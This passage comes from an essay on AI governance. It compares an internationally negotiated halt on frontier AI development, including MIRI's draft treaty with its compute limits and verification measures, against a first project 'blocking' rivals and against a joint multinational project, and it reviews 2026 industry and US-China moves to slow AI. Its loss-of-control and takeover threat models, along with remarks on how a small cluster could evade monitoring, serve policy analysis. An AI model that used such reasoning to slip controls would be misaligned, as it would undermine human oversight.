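Christiano thinks ordinary politics is the better way to get such rules. A company with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and he writes that states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Preferring to rely on such a company would require extreme confidence about how governments will behave, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify it. Christiano isn't optimistic about politics, though. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would meet a challenge like this, and the response to Covid lowered his confidence.

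### An international halt

The main alternative to a block is an agreement among governments to stop developing more powerful AI. Much of the detailed work on this comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Barnett and Scher, of that team, distinguish an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the laws, institutions and technical controls that would let governments stop dangerous AI development, and the Halt is the decision to use it. Someone who isn't yet convinced of the danger could still support building the Off Switch.

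They compare this route with three others. In "Light-Touch", companies continue much as they do now. In a "US National Project", the American government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", states hold one another back as the supporters of MAIM expect. They then rate each route on each danger. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

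| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who made these ratings, favour a halt, and they rated one that governments had already managed to set up. They concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy, since someone would still have to decide how development should resume. The national project is the closest of the four to one project blocking the rest, and it gets the worst ratings for everything except misuse.

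The team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to prohibit training DeepSeek's R1 again, since that took about 4×10^24 FLOP.

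Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier for the hidden cluster, a run on 16 H100s would pass the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. The owner of a small private cluster could therefore evade monitoring but not easily complete a banned run.

The limits would weaken as algorithms improved. If the compute needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would take 2.7×10^25 FLOP to train today. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder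 to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

A ban on research is the hardest part to enforce because ideas take up no space and use no electricity. A 2026 follow-up from the same team, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, takes no position on which research to forbid, but gives methods for training at distant sites as an example of work that could undermine verification. Another proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), concentrates on hardware. Its "Compute Pause Button" would let large clusters run only when authorised people or automated controls allow it.

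The coalition would have to be nearly universal. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft also says that its terms leave existing chips in use, so a state that broke the treaty openly might build a superintelligence before others could react. Scrapping the chips and the chip factories could extend that time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

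In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argued that governments should stop large-scale development of general AI everywhere, with a possible exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold. The book describes the same danger as *AGI Ruin* but proposes a different remedy. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, and that the first project would have to align an AI just well enough to stop the others. He and Soares now want governments to act before anyone has such an AI.

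His doubts about alignment make this change easy to understand. If no project can align an AI strong enough for a pivotal act in the few months it has, then the first project can't use one to block the rest, and a halt is the better option even if it is unlikely. A halt could also leave time for other candidates on Arbital's list, such as enhancing human intelligence. The best-known supporter of the pivotal act now puts his public effort into a route that is inadequate or too dangerous according to premise 7. This leaves the premise with fewer defenders, though it doesn't refute it.

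### One joint project

Some people propose keeping a single developer but sharing control of it among states. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only institution in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would forbid all other projects. The MIRI draft also mentions a globally monitored project, but as one possible condition for lifting a halt.

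A joint project would remove the main reason to rush. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues analysed, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of an AI disaster when each sees the other's success as equally bad. A single team can take every precaution because it has no rival. Members would also have less to fear from the superintelligence, because each would have a say in how the project used it.

But sharing control doesn't make the AI any easier to align, so premise 4 would be as doubtful as before. The model includes only the risk from haste. Members might also disagree about when the AI was ready, and any member with access could copy the weights and leave with the same AI, although probably with fewer chips. States that never joined would face a ban on their own projects backed by the world's only superintelligence, so to them a joint project could look much like a larger first project blocking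 the rest.

### Whether governments would agree

Wentworth doubts that governments can stop AI, because they have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. The United States suspended funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017 and again in May 2025. This record partly supports Wentworth, since the limits were intermittent and applied only to government-funded research. But a ban on large AI training runs would be easier to enforce, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, while virus research needs a modest laboratory and a few skilled people. The ban would, however, face opposition from a far richer industry.

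Arms control has a better record than Wentworth's example suggests. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are now nine, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and each let the other's inspectors onto its bases. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, however, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

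Agreements on AI would work much better if each side could check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think states could do this, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian uses of AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is in 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence now sell their best models to offices and programmers, and train them in the same kind of data centre that serves those customers. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips were doing, not just where they were.

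Another problem is that treaties can take years to negotiate. The talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles began in 1981. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Negotiators would have to agree on limits while the technology changed every few months, and they would also need AI companies to cooperate.

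### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slower AI development in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed a three-part plan. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

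Amodei became more specific on 30 November, when he set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new leading model or using it internally, and let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Government-approved auditors would test the models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), officials could stop the training or internal use of a model that failed to meet safety standards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and officials could extend the wait.

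If a generation of models takes six months to develop, a wait of two or three months per generation would slow progress by a quarter to a third. If only American companies had to wait and Chinese developers kept their pace, a half-year American lead would be gone after two or three generations. This is a strong reason to want China to accept the same rule.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to make future models more capable. Epoch AI estimates that scores on the capabilities index rise by 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is less than two points. Claude Fable 5.2 was eight points ahead of Google's Argon, so Anthropic could delay without losing its lead. A company in third place might find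 the same choice harder.

OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they want limits on how far a superintelligence can exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each further step. They also want common standards, so that a company that spends longer on safety doesn't lose to faster rivals. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to stop development. Amodei wrote that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example, and so encourages others to race too.

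Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, and Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced another. Neither has become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which may help the American bill, though the president could veto it. The public seems more concerned than the politicians. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, though that doesn't mean they would support a treaty with China.

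The American and Chinese governments have been talking about AI, with difficulty, since 2023. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as academic and turned to export controls. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Later in 2024, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

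In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The announcement gave no date for opening the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. One specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says each country would first have to require its own companies to report incidents. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that these modest results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

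Before Trump and Xi met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this agreement. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants a central role for the United Nations, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

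None of these steps is binding. Anthropic could legally begin training tomorrow, and either government could abandon the dialogue without breaking a treaty. The strongest legal measure that November was the rule on renting chips, which the United States imposed on China three days before the leaders met. The events of 2026 show that companies and governments will now say publicly that AI may be moving too fast, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals will accept limits they can't escape.

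Negotiating a halt can be a better choice than attempting a block, even if the negotiations will probably fail. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent if nobody acts. Suppose also that a block has a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe itself and, if it doesn't, a 33 per cent chance of working, which is the combined probability of premises 2 to 6 at 80 per cent each. Attempting the block then leaves a risk of about 40 per cent. Negotiating a halt would do equally well with a 20 per cent chance of success, provided that failed negotiations left the danger unchanged. If the block had only a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the negotiations would need a 26 per cent chance of success to match it.

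Failed negotiations might do harm, because a halt that only careful developers obeyed would leave the careless ones in front. But governments can start negotiating now, while a block has to wait for an AI that nobody has yet. Nobody has good evidence on whether the chance of a halt is nearer to 2 per cent or 30 per cent, and premise 7 depends heavily on the answer.

### A state that refuses

Any halt needs a way to deal with a state that won't join. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions. If these failed, its members could use other means to disrupt the state's project. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in a 2023 article for *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated a ban.

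A coalition that enforces a halt on a state that refuses it uses the same means as a block. It destroys the state's property, or threatens to, without the state's consent. Yudkowsky's complaint about Critch's immune system applies here too, because a treaty that sounds peaceful may depend on air strikes. It would be dishonest to present a halt as the option without force.

Under a halt, the states that enforce the ban also give up building a superintelligence, whereas a successful block leaves the first project with one and everyone else at its mercy. A state that refuses the halt loses a technology but does not become subject to another state that has it, so it has less reason to risk a war. In the earlier example, a rival that thought being blocked was half as bad as a major war would accept a 15 per cent risk of war to prevent it. If it thought a halt was only a tenth as bad as the war,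 with the other estimates unchanged, it would accept a 3 per cent risk.

Enforcing a halt also doesn't require a superintelligence. Governments would use inspectors, sanctions and ordinary weapons, so they would not have to trust an AI with the task, and they could stop at any stage if the other side agreed to comply.

This difference could disappear over time. If the Executive Council started a joint project while still forbidding everyone else to build AI, the excluded states would be in nearly the same position as if a single project had blocked them. Smaller states might suspect from the start that the great powers intended this, especially if those states had no vote on when to end the halt.

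Whether a coalition could enforce a halt also depends on which country refuses to stop. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably stop a small country's project without a major war. But no outside force could safely compel the United States or China to stop, because both have nuclear weapons. A halt would therefore last only as long as both countries wanted it.
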